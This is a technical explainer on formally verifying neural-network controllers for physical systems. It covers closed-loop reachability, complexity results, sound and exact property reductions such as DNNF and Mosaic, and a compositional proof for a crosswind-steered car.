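# Formal verification of learned controllers by reducing safety properties

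## Learned controllers, safety requirements and what a reduction must preserve

Formal verification of a learned controller is the attempt to prove mathematically that a physical system steered by a neural network never enters an unsafe state. The controller reads the system's state, or sensor data about it, and chooses an action. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, and equations of motion describe it. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) or by having a network imitate an older control method. Proving safety directly for the network and plant together is usually infeasible, so verifiers translate the problem into easier ones, often about the network alone. Such a translation is called a reduction, and only some reductions guarantee that solving the easier problems proves the original requirement.

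### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control makes a plain example. A car follows a lead car and must keep a safe distance from it. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, use this as a benchmark in a yearly competition for tools that verify neural-network control systems. The state consists of six numbers: the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command a_c, which stays constant until the next reading. The car's actual acceleration a follows the command with a lag and a little air drag:

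da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001·v²

Write x(k) for the state at control step k, π for the controller, and f for the plant's motion over one step. Then

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))).

In this closed loop, each action changes the state that the controller reads next. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define the system in the same way and ignore the motion between control steps. For the car, computing f exactly would require solving the equations of motion over 0.1 seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying such loops by case splitting, uses a simpler forward Euler step, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the current state.

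The cruise controller in that paper has five layers of 20 rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The whole network is therefore a piecewise linear function, made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

A safety property needs two sets, the allowed starting states X₀ and the unsafe states U. For the car, U contains every state in which the distance is less than 10 + 1.4·v, where v is the following car's speed. Over a fixed horizon of N steps the property is

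for all x(0) ∈ X₀ and all k ∈ {0, …, N}: x(k) ∉ U,

and for all time it is

for all x(0) ∈ X₀ and all k ≥ 0: x(k) ∉ U.

Reachable sets can express the same statements. Let R(0) = X₀, and let R(k+1) contain f(x, π(x)) for every x in R(k). The system is safe when no R(k) within the horizon overlaps U.

In the benchmark, the lead car suddenly brakes, and the horizon is five seconds, or 50 control steps. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, while the required distance is initially about 52 metres. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds of computing time. Their proofs cover only those five seconds. A guarantee for all time usually relies on an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains X₀ and that no single step can leave.

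An open-loop query leaves the plant out. It has the form

for all z ∈ Z: π(z) ∈ Y,

where Z is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. "Whenever the gap is short and closing, the commanded acceleration is negative" is such a query. It can hold while the car still crashes, because the braking is too weak. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the two kinds of question step-wise and multi-step. They point out that a controller can be robust at every single step and still violate safety through errors that compound over a long run.

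Open-loop benchmarks also include much larger networks than closed-loop ones. The closed-loop controllers in the ARCH competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-loop benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. This difference in network size is a large part of the appeal of turning closed-loop questions into open-loop ones.

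### Why good test results are not enough

The safety property covers all of the infinitely many starting states in X₀, but a test campaign can check only finitely many. Suppose that one starting state in a million leads to a collision. Ten thousand random test runs will then all pass with probability 0.99, and even a million runs will miss the fault more than a third of the time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, takes the view that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

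Safety violations vary in how hard they are to find. In one competition benchmark, a double pendulum with a controller labelled "more robust", two of the tools refuted the safety property with a run from the corner of the starting box where all four coordinates take their largest value. A corner is an obvious place to look, but Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers planted violations that the standard gradient-based search has difficulty finding.

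A single run that violates a safety property refutes it, provided the system can actually produce that run. Numerical simulation introduces rounding and integration errors, so CORA's developers, who work on a closed-loop verification tool, recheck each violating simulation with a set-based analysis before reporting a violation.

### Why direct proof is hard

Part of the difficulty lies in the network. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) study the basic open-loop question of whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, repairing gaps in a proof that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly given a suitable hint, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

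The hint is a list of which ReLUs are active (input zero or more) and which are inactive. Once the list is fixed, every ReLU becomes a linear function and the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But a cruise controller with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, about 10³⁰, although many of them can't occur for any actual input.

The problem remains hard in the worst case under several obvious simplifications. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Having few inputs does not make it easy in general either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that naive enumeration, whose running time has the number of inputs in the exponent, is essentially optimal under a standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Soltanalian (2026), in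 *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds small random noise to every weight and proves that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed this way, under another standard assumption (NP ⊄ BPP). The hardness therefore does not depend on precisely aligned weights. These are all worst-case theorems. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard, and current tools solve many practical queries.

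The loop adds a different difficulty. A hybrid automaton is a model that mixes discrete switching with continuous motion, as a digital controller and a physical plant do together. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that reachability for such systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This holds even for automata whose only continuous variables are ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. The paper also identifies a decidable class, in which each variable moves independently within fixed rate limits and takes a fresh value whenever those limits change. The car is outside this class because its rates depend on its state.

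Even with a simpler plant, it is still undecidable whether a closed loop stays safe for all time. Schilling and Zimmermann use a trivial plant whose next state is the network's output. They build a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a two-counter machine. Such a machine is a minimal computer with a current program line and two whole-number counters, which it can increase, decrease or test for zero. The three state variables hold the line number and the counters, so running the closed loop runs the program. The loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide halting for all such programs.

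Verifying safety over a fixed number of steps, N, is easier for a plant of this kind. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat sides) to a finite union of polyhedra, so a computer can in principle calculate exactly which states are reachable in N steps. This method does not work for nonlinear plants. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats the problem as undecidable for such plants even over a bounded time interval, and instead looks for a set that contains all the reachable states, and possibly others, but no unsafe ones.

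### How a network verifier works

A network verifier answers open-loop queries, and it starts by negating the property. To prove that π(z) ∈ Y for every z in Z, it looks for a z in Z with π(z) outside Y. The input files in VNN-COMP describe this counterexample, so "unsat" means that no such input exists and the property holds, while "sat" comes with a violating input. Many tools first search quickly for a violation. If they find none, they compute bounds layer by layer, using the input ranges to bound each neuron's weighted sum, then its ReLU, and so on to the output. The leading tools propagate linear functions of the inputs instead of number ranges, which keeps track of how neurons depend on each other. If the final bounds exclude every violating output, the property is proved.

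The bounds are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem. It cuts the input region into smaller pieces, or treats the active and inactive cases of one ReLU separately, and computes tighter bounds for each case. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until every case has a proof, some case yields a real violation, or time runs out without an answer. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with violations. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds but never splits, proved 544. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not explain the whole difference. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 150 for each wrong one, and scored zero when they gave no answer.

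### Sound, complete and exact reductions

Let P be the original property and Q₁, …, Qₘ the simpler problems that replace it. The reduction is

- sound if (Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₘ) ⇒ P,
- complete if P ⇒ (Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₘ),
- exact if P ⇔ (Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₘ).

Soundness carries proofs back to the original problem. Completeness carries violations back, because P ⇒ Qᵢ is the same statement as "if Qᵢ is false, then P is false". With a reduction that is sound but incomplete, a violation of Qᵢ leaves the safety of the system open. (For verifiers the word has a related use: a complete verifier always reaches a proof or a violation, given enough time.)

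Splitting an input region in two is an exact reduction, since a property holds on the whole region exactly when it holds on both halves. Many useful reductions are only sound. Daggitt (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, gives an example with a car exposed to wind. A proof about the whole system, written in the proof-checking language Agda, shows that the car is safe if the network meets a single condition on the network alone. With conditions of this kind, the car can be safe even when the network breaks the condition, because the network may break it only at states the car never visits.

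Real verification efforts chain several reductions together. Let P₀ be the property of the physical system and Pₙ the query that a tool finally solves. If every link is sound, then

Pₙ ⇒ Pₙ₋₁ ⇒ … ⇒ P₁ ⇒ P₀,

and a proof of Pₙ proves P₀. If P₂ does not imply P₁, the proof establishes P₂ and goes no further, however rigorous the other links are. In the cruise-control example, replacing the continuous motion by Euler steps is a link that needs its own argument. Someone has to bound the error of each step and rule out a violation between two control instants.

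In the ARCH competition's single-pendulum benchmark, a small change to the model changed whether the property held. Three tools proved the property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, and a simulation of that version violated the property. Neither the proofs nor the violation therefore carries over to the other version.

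A sound link can also prevent the chain from proving a true property. Suppose that P₁ is true, but the reduction replaces it with a stronger statement P₂ that is false. If all later links are sound, Pₙ implies P₂, so Pₙ is also false and no verifier can prove it. Proving P₁ through this chain requires replacing the link between P₁ and P₂ with one that strengthens the property less.

In the quadrotor benchmark, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach computed sets too coarse to prove it, and succeeded only from a starting box a hundred times narrower in each of six directions. CORA proved the full property in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in 58 minutes after cutting the starting box into 1,024 pieces. The property was therefore true, and JuliaReach had failed to prove it because of its approximation. For a spacecraft-docking benchmark, nobody yet knows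 whether the property is false or the approximations are too coarse. The simulations look stable, but CORA's computed set grows out of control, and no tool in the competition has proved the property or found a violation for the full starting set.

### Over-approximation

These sets are over-approximations. An over-approximation contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. If R̃ contains the reachable set R, then

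R̃ ∩ U = ∅ ⇒ R ∩ U = ∅,

and the reverse implication fails in general. A tiny network shows both directions. Let π(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|, for inputs between −1 and 1. The real outputs lie between 0 and 1. Simple bounds place each ReLU between 0 and 1, and so their sum between 0 and 2.

- Is the output always at most 2.5? The bound 2 is below 2.5, so this is proved.
- Is the output always at most 1.5? The bound 2 is above 1.5, so there is no proof, although the claim is true.

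An output of 2 would require z to be both 1 and −1, so it is a spurious counterexample, one that exists only in the approximation. Splitting the inputs at zero removes it, because one of the ReLUs is constantly zero on each half. The bound then drops to 1, which proves the second claim too. An over-approximation can refute a property only if it lies entirely inside the unsafe set, since every real behaviour is then unsafe.

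A finite set of test runs, by contrast, is an under-approximation, so one unsafe run disproves the property, but no number of safe runs can prove it. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entry, estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports "unsat" when that estimated range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". If |z| were sampled only for z between −0.9 and 0.9, the same method would give the false result that the output never exceeds 0.95, although an input of 1 gives an output of 1.

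## Rewriting a property of the network into queries a verifier accepts

A network verifier can answer an open-loop query only if the query is written in a form it supports. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such queries, long allowed only linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a single network. Adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that alter a classifier's answer, are even more limited. They work only on robustness properties, which require every input in some region to get the same class.

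Designers therefore often change the network to express a property in a form the verifier accepts. Each such rewriting is a reduction, so it must be sound. Ladner and colleagues give two examples from the 2026 verifier competition. In an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer. In a power-grid benchmark, the constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the designers built the constraints into extra network layers.

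### Turning linear properties into robustness problems

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, give an automatic rewriting for properties built from linear constraints. It turns a network π with n inputs into modified networks π₁, …, πₖ with two outputs each, and replaces the property with k robustness problems of the same form:

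for all u ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ: πᵢ(u)₀ > πᵢ(u)₁.

Class 0 means "no violation" and class 1 means "violation". The formula requires output 0 to be larger than output 1 everywhere in the unit cube, so a tie counts as a violation.

Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. It receives 200 × 200 grey pixels, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a steering angle s and a probability p that the drone is about to hit something. When a collision is unlikely, the drone should not turn sharply:

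for all z ∈ [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: if p ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ s ≤ 5°.

The algorithm starts by negating the property, which gives a description of the violations:

p ≤ 0.1 and (s < −5 or s > 5).

It then puts this description into disjunctive normal form. That is a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative, called a disjunct, is a list of inequalities joined by "and":

(p ≤ 0.1 and s < −5) or (p ≤ 0.1 and s > 5).

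Every violation satisfies at least one disjunct. The algorithm builds one robustness problem per disjunct, so DroNet's property becomes two problems.

Next, the algorithm writes each disjunct as a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the form A·w ≤ b. The vector w lists the network's outputs followed by its inputs, and each inequality supplies one row of A and one entry of b. Multiplying by −1 turns "greater than" into "less than", so s > 5 becomes −s < −5. The algorithm also replaces each strict inequality with a non-strict one by lowering the right-hand side to the next smaller number that the computer can represent. Leaving out that tiny shift for the moment, the disjunct for s > 5 is

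p ≤ 0.1 and −s ≤ −5.

The algorithm then adds a prefix, a layer in front of the network that maps the unit cube to the actual input range. If an input runs from l to h, the prefix computes z = l + (h − l)·u. For a cruise controller whose speed input runs from 20 to 40 m/s, this is z = 20 + 20u. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, so its prefix changes nothing. In general, the prefix maps the unit cube to the smallest box that contains the permitted inputs. A constraint that no box can express, such as z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, stays in the polytope, so the algorithm also copies the input values to the end of the network, where the added output layers can use them.

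Those output layers form the suffix. Its hidden layer has one ReLU per inequality and computes ReLU(A·w − b), the amount by which each inequality fails, or zero if it holds. Output 0 is the sum of these amounts, and output 1 is always zero. For the s > 5 disjunct,

y₀ = ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − s), y₁ = 0.

Suppose that DroNet outputs p = 0.05 and s = 3, which is safe. Then

y₀ = ReLU(−0.05) + ReLU(2) = 0 + 2 = 2,

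which is greater than y₁, so the modified network reports class 0. Now suppose that it outputs p = 0.05 and s = 8, a sharp turn with no obstacle in sight. Then

y₀ = ReLU(−0.05) + ReLU(−3) = 0 + 0 = 0,

which ties with y₁, and the robustness property fails. For the same output, the suffix for s < −5 computes ReLU(−0.05) + ReLU(8 + 5) = 13 and reports no violation, but one failed problem is enough to refute the original property. If the collision probability were 0.4, an angle of 8 degrees would be allowed, and the s > 5 suffix would give 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, again class 0.

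### Why the rewriting is exact

Shriver and colleagues prove that

π has the original property ⇔ every πᵢ has its robustness property,

which makes this an exact reduction. Any violation satisfies some disjunct, the prefix reaches every input that could satisfy it, and the suffix's sum is zero exactly on that disjunct's polytope. The prefix may also reach inputs that the property excludes, since a box can be larger than the permitted region. At those inputs one of the copied input constraints fails, its ReLU is positive, and the network reports class 0.

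The theorem assumes that the input and output constraints are unions of convex polytopes, each described by finitely many linear inequalities. It covers properties involving several networks, because the algorithm can join them side by side into one network. An engineer could use this to check that a compressed copy of a controller always gives nearly the same output as the original.

Replacing strict inequalities relies on each number having a next representable number. At s = 5, which the property allows, the unshifted suffix gives ReLU(5 − 5) = 0 and reports a false violation. The shift changes the term to ReLU(5 + δ − s), where δ is the gap between 5 and the next representable number, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. At s = 5 the term then equals δ, which is positive. No 32-bit number lies inside the gap, so no violation is missed. The real numbers have no next number, and Shriver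 and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their proof depends on one.

This matters for proofs because many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on the real numbers. With the shift, an angle strictly between 5 and 5 + δ would violate the original property while the suffix output class 0, so the reduction would be unsound. Without the shift, the reduction counts s = 5 as a violation and is sound over the real numbers. The only drawback is that a network that steers at exactly 5 degrees fails the check.

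### What the rewriting achieved in tests

Shriver and colleagues first checked how many published properties their algorithm covers. It handled 16 of 17 existing benchmarks in full. Their program, DNNF, accepts only boxes as input regions, so it handled 13 in full. The one benchmark the algorithm did not cover was an adaptive cruise controller with a property about the car's behaviour over time. The reduction converts one open-loop question exactly into another, but it does not remove the plant from a closed-loop question.

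They then ran five adversarial attacks and a fuzzer, a program that tries random inputs, on the rewritten problems. For comparison, they ran four verifiers, with an hour and eight processor cores for each job. The largest difference was on DAVE, a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs. They tested 50 properties on both a small version with 10,277 neurons and the original with 82,669, for 100 problems in total. The attacks found 82 violations. The verifiers found 33 of these, all on the small network. Moving to the large network raised the attacks' median time only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

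DroNet has more than 475,000 neurons, and the verifiers could not handle its structure, but two of the attacks found violations of all ten steering properties. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, are much smaller, with 300 neurons and five inputs. The verifier Neurify was often faster than the attacks on these networks, although the attacks found three additional violations. The fuzzer did better than any attack on ACAS Xu but found no violations on DAVE, whose input space is far too large to cover at random. The median time to find a violation across all benchmarks was 16 seconds.

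These results concern finding faults, but ERAN, one of the four verifiers, was designed for proofs and could not produce violations. Several other failures came from network structures that the verifiers of the time did not support, though α,β-CROWN now accepts most common structures. The DroNet properties cover every possible pattern of 40,000 pixels, including patterns that no camera would record, so a violation refutes the property as written but does not show that a real flight would go wrong.

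For proofs, the same group built the reduction into DNNV, a framework that gives different verifiers a common input language. DNNV's *Property Reduction* page describes a version for verifiers that check output values instead of classes, where the final property is y₀ > 0.

An equivalent problem can still be harder to prove. Suppose a verifier has bounded DroNet's outputs over some set of images and found p between 0 and 0.5 and s between 0 and 8. According to these bounds, both ReLUs in the s > 5 suffix could be zero at once, so the lower bound on y₀ is zero and the proof fails, even if the real network turns sharply only when p is high. The verifier has to split the set of images until the bounds reflect the connection between p and s. In Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, networks are deliberately rewritten into equivalent ones on which the same property is harder to verify.

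Each disjunct requires its own run, so the number of problems also matters. In 2026 Shriver entered a new tool, Agate, which uses a similar transformation but merges all the subproblems into one network. A ReLU network can do this by computing the minimum of the sums, which is zero exactly when some disjunct holds. It can compute the minimum because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Agate came last, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples, so its score is poor evidence of how well merging works.

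### When the normal form explodes

Disjunctive normal form can be enormously longer than the original formula. Take a formula with k either-or choices that must all be settled:

(a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and … and (aₖ or bₖ).

A conjunction of k two-way disjunctions has 2ᵏ disjuncts in disjunctive normal form, one for each way of choosing one alternative from every disjunction. Twenty disjunctions give about a million disjuncts, and forty give about a trillion.

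Conditions that come from a proof about the whole physical system often have this shape, and they contain products and squares as well. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, meet both problems. Their queries for an aircraft collision-avoidance system contain up to 112 different basic constraints, nested up to nine levels deep. A simpler example is the stopping distance in their cruise-control model,

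d ≥ v²/(2B),

where d is the gap to the car in front, v the relative speed and B the strongest possible braking. The square puts this condition outside the reduction of Shriver and colleagues. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that uses an ordinary linear verifier to answer queries with polynomial constraints and any logical structure.

Mosaic begins by enclosing each polynomial constraint between linear ones over a bounded range. With B = 100, as in their experiments, the stopping condition is d ≥ v²/200. For speeds between 0 and 100, a stricter linear condition guarantees it:

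(v > 50 and d ≥ 50) or (v ≤ 50 and d ≥ 12.5) ⇒ d ≥ v²/200.

The condition also guarantees a looser linear one:

d ≥ v²/200 ⇒ (v > 50 and d ≥ 12.5) or (v ≤ 50 and d ≥ 0).

Mosaic adds such implications to the query and keeps the original constraint. The implications hold everywhere in the range, so the enlarged query is equivalent to the old one. Using more pieces gives a closer fit.

The next step uses the linear input constraints to divide the input space into non-overlapping regions, which Teuber and colleagues call azulejos, after the Portuguese tiles. For each tile, Mosaic puts all the unsafe output regions that apply there into a single query. In one of the paper's illustrations, seven unsafe regions lie above three input ranges. Mosaic produces three queries, while plain expansion produces seven and would have a verifier compute the network's outputs for the same inputs several times.

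A logic solver lists the possible combinations of constraints, and an arithmetic solver discards contradictory ones, such as "v > 50 and v < 40", as the list grows. Teuber and colleagues compare the resulting numbers:

| Query | Combinations from plain expansion (upper bound) | Combinations without contradictions | Mosaic's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
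| Aircraft, after "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

The figure of 39 trillion combinations is a calculated upper bound. DNNV does not support polynomial constraints, so nobody ran it on these queries, and its rewriting rules might produce fewer combinations. The table shows that removing contradictions accounts for nearly all of the saving, while grouping the remaining cases by tile reduces their number by a further factor of between 3.5 and 5.8. DNNV removes contradictions too, but a program that first writes out the full normal form would have to generate trillions of combinations before it could discard the contradictory ones. Mosaic needed about 78,500 calls to the arithmetic solver for the largest query.

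### How Mosaic removes false alarms

Mosaic drops the polynomial constraints from each query and sends the query to a linear verifier. If the verifier proves every query, the original property holds, because the remaining linear constraints allow every real violation. They may also allow others, so a violation the verifier finds may be spurious.

Mosaic checks whether a violation of the linear query is real by examining the region around it. Each input belongs to a region where the same ReLUs are active, so the network is an affine function there (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Mosaic uses the verifier to list every region that contains such a violation. For each one, it gives the affine function and the original polynomial constraints to an arithmetic solver, which determines whether any point in the region is a real violation.

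Take an invented rule that the commanded acceleration a must be negative whenever d < v²/200. For speeds above 50, the linear version of the danger condition is d < 50. Suppose that the verifier reports a violation at v = 60 and d = 22, in a region where v runs from 55 to 70, d runs from 20 to 25, and the network computes

a = 0.2d − 3.

The reported point is spurious, because 60²/200 is 18 and the gap of 22 is large enough. But the region also contains the point v = 70, d = 20, where the required distance is 24.5 and the network commands an acceleration of 1, so the violation is real. If the region had ended at v = 60, the required distance would never exceed 18, and Mosaic would have discarded the whole region at once.

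This last step restores completeness. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ affine regions, so rejecting whole regions must finish, whereas rejecting spurious violations one point at a time might never end because a region contains infinitely many points. The check on each region is exact because known algorithms can decide whether any set of polynomial constraints over the real numbers has a solution. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for a piecewise linear network and bounded ranges for all inputs and outputs, the algorithm returns "unsafe" exactly when an actual violation exists within those ranges.

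Splitting the inputs more finely does not give the same guarantee as an exact solver. For example, v² − 2v + 1 ≥ 0 is true for every v, and the left side is zero at v = 1. A program that bounds each term separately on the interval from 1 − h to 1 + h gets a lower bound of h² − 4h, which stays negative however small h becomes. An exact solver proves the statement by rewriting the left side as (v − 1)². In practice, one of the aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe would have remained unproved with linear approximation alone.

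A general arithmetic solver could in principle receive the entire network together with the polynomial constraints. The worst-case running times show why this fails. For M basic constraints, N ReLUs and I network inputs, they grow like

2^(M + 2^(N + I)) for the direct method, and
2^(M + N + 2^I) for Mosaic.

The cruise controller used to test Mosaic has two inputs and 256 ReLUs. The tower of exponents therefore contains 2²⁵⁸ for the direct method and 2² for Mosaic, because Mosaic's arithmetic solver does not process the individual ReLUs. Six general solvers failed on this network and on a retrained version of it. One ran out of memory, three hit a 12-hour limit, and two stopped without an answer. Mosaic found violations in the original in 87 seconds and settled the query for the retrained version in 124 seconds.

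More precise linear pieces did not always help. With no approximation of the polynomial terms, verifying the original network took 228 seconds and produced 5,658 spurious regions. The coarsest approximation reduced this to 87 seconds and 1,889 regions, but the next finer setting took 300 seconds and produced 5,604. Teuber and colleagues suspect that finer settings create more queries, and that a simplification they apply afterwards sometimes loosens the bounds.

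The completeness theorem also assumes that the arithmetic solver has as much time as it needs. When the same team analysed a controller that steers a Zeppelin through wind, they stopped each check after four seconds. In 4.1 hours they obtained a list of regions that together cover every unsafe input, along with 72 regions in which they had confirmed a violation. The unconfirmed regions on the list may be false alarms.

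### How large a network can be when the proof covers every input

Many published results on large networks cover small neighbourhoods of individual images, but a controller's condition usually has to hold for every state in its operating range. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues analysed over a full operating range had 270 ReLUs, in six layers of 45. They put the networks in earlier work on comparable full-range properties at about 100 ReLUs, while local robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands.

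Since then, verifiers have improved most clearly in speed. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 property-network pairs, covering ten properties over large parts of the input space. In the original experiments, each pair took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per pair.

Another competition benchmark, cersyve, covers an entire bounded state space. Each instance merges the controller, the plant's equations and the safety constraints into one network with two to six inputs, much as DNNF adds a suffix. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six, within a total budget of about 18 minutes. SuperSimple, the entry that computes bounds without splitting, found the six violations but proved none of the other six. These merged networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, while the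 270-ReLU aircraft network has more than 10,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. The cersyve results therefore don't show that full-range proofs now work on larger networks.

Some full-range properties are harder because they compare two runs of the network. Global robustness, for example, requires that similar inputs anywhere in the range receive similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies case splitting to this problem. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing verifiers handle at most tens of neurons for global robustness, compared with thousands for local robustness.

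Verifiers can also accept more kinds of query directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a new version of the query format that allows several networks in one query and gives every query a precise mathematical meaning. It also supports nonlinear operations, so designers no longer have to compute a squared speed in an extra network layer. The 2026 competition included a first nonlinear cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN scored highest on it, but scores are relative to the best tool, so they do not show how many instances it solved.

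## Deriving a condition on the controller from a proof about the whole system

A network verifier needs an open-loop query, and the safety property of a closed loop does not supply one. Someone first has to find a condition on the controller alone that is strong enough to keep the whole system safe. Daggitt describes a general scheme for this. Write N for the network, S for the ordinary software around it, W for the model of the physical world and Φ for the safety property. The goal is to prove Φ(W(S(N))), and the scheme splits it into two statements about a condition ψ:

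ψ(N), and

for every function f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the first statement. People prove the second in a proof assistant, a program that lets them write the proof as code and checks every step with a small core program called the kernel. Substituting N for f then gives the safety property, so the reduction is sound.

The second half needs no knowledge of the network because it assumes only that f is a function satisfying ψ. The network's weights never appear in this proof, so a larger network doesn't make it harder. If engineers retrain the network, they have to prove ψ(N) again, but the proof about the system still holds. They can also finish that proof before any network exists, and then train one to satisfy ψ.

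Choosing ψ is difficult. If ψ(f) is Φ(W(S(f))), the second statement is trivial and the first is the original problem. If ψ requires f to equal a textbook control law exactly, the second statement may be easy to prove, but no trained network will satisfy the first. A useful ψ lets f deviate from a good control law by a margin that the proof about the system determines.

### The crosswind car

Daggitt's main example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990 with a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Let p(k) be the car's position relative to the centre line at step k, v(k) its sideways velocity, w(k) the wind speed and s(k) the sensor's reading of the position. At each step the wind shifts by d and the sensor makes an error e:

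w(k+1) = w(k) + d(k+1), with |d| ≤ 1
p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + w(k+1)
s(k+1) = p(k+1) + e(k+1), with |e| ≤ 0.25
v(k+1) = v(k) + c(s(k+1), s(k))

The controller c reads the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in velocity. The safety property is that |p(k)| stays below 3 for all time, and the condition ψ is

for all x₀, x₁ between −3.25 and 3.25: |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The expression 2x₀ − x₁ equals x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), which is where the car will be next if it moves as far as it did in the last step. ψ requires the controller's velocity change to cancel that predicted position to within 1.25 units. For example, if the readings are 0 and then 2, the predicted position is 4, which is off the road, and the velocity change must be between −5.25 and −2.75.

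To see why this is enough, write out the position two steps ahead:

p(k+2) = p(k+1) + v(k+1) + w(k+2)
= p(k+1) + v(k) + c(s(k+1), s(k)) + w(k+1) + d(k+2).

The equation for p(k+1) shows that v(k) + w(k+1) = p(k+1) − p(k). Neither the wind speed nor the velocity needs to appear separately, so

p(k+2) = 2p(k+1) − p(k) + c(s(k+1), s(k)) + d(k+2).

The controller sees readings and not positions, so the last step replaces each p with s − e:

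p(k+2) = [c(s(k+1), s(k)) + 2s(k+1) − s(k)] − 2e(k+1) + e(k) + d(k+2).

The bracket is the quantity that ψ limits to less than 1.25. The other three terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size. Therefore

|p(k+2)| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.

This bound relies on ψ, which covers only readings up to 3.25, so the proof must also show by induction that the readings stay in that range. Suppose that the car starts on the centre line with no sideways velocity, no wind and a reading of zero. Then p(0) = 0 and p(1) = d(1), which is at most 1 in size, so both positions are on the road. The base case needs two positions because the formula uses two. Next, suppose that p(k) and p(k+1) are both on the road. The sensor error is at most 0.25, so both readings are within 3.25, ψ applies, and p(k+2) is on the road too. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

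The same argument gives an inductive invariant, the set of states with

|p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2.

The wind speed has no limit here and can grow by one unit at every step. A tool that kept separate ranges for w and v would have to widen both indefinitely, whereas the invariant bounds only the sum of p, w and v.

The limit of 1.25 in ψ is the road's half-width of 3 units minus at most 0.75 for the effect of sensor error and 1 for wind. For a half-width R, a sensor error of at most ε and a wind shift of at most δ, the limit becomes R − 3ε − δ. On this road, with the same wind, a sensor error of up to 0.7 would make the limit negative, and no controller could meet the condition.

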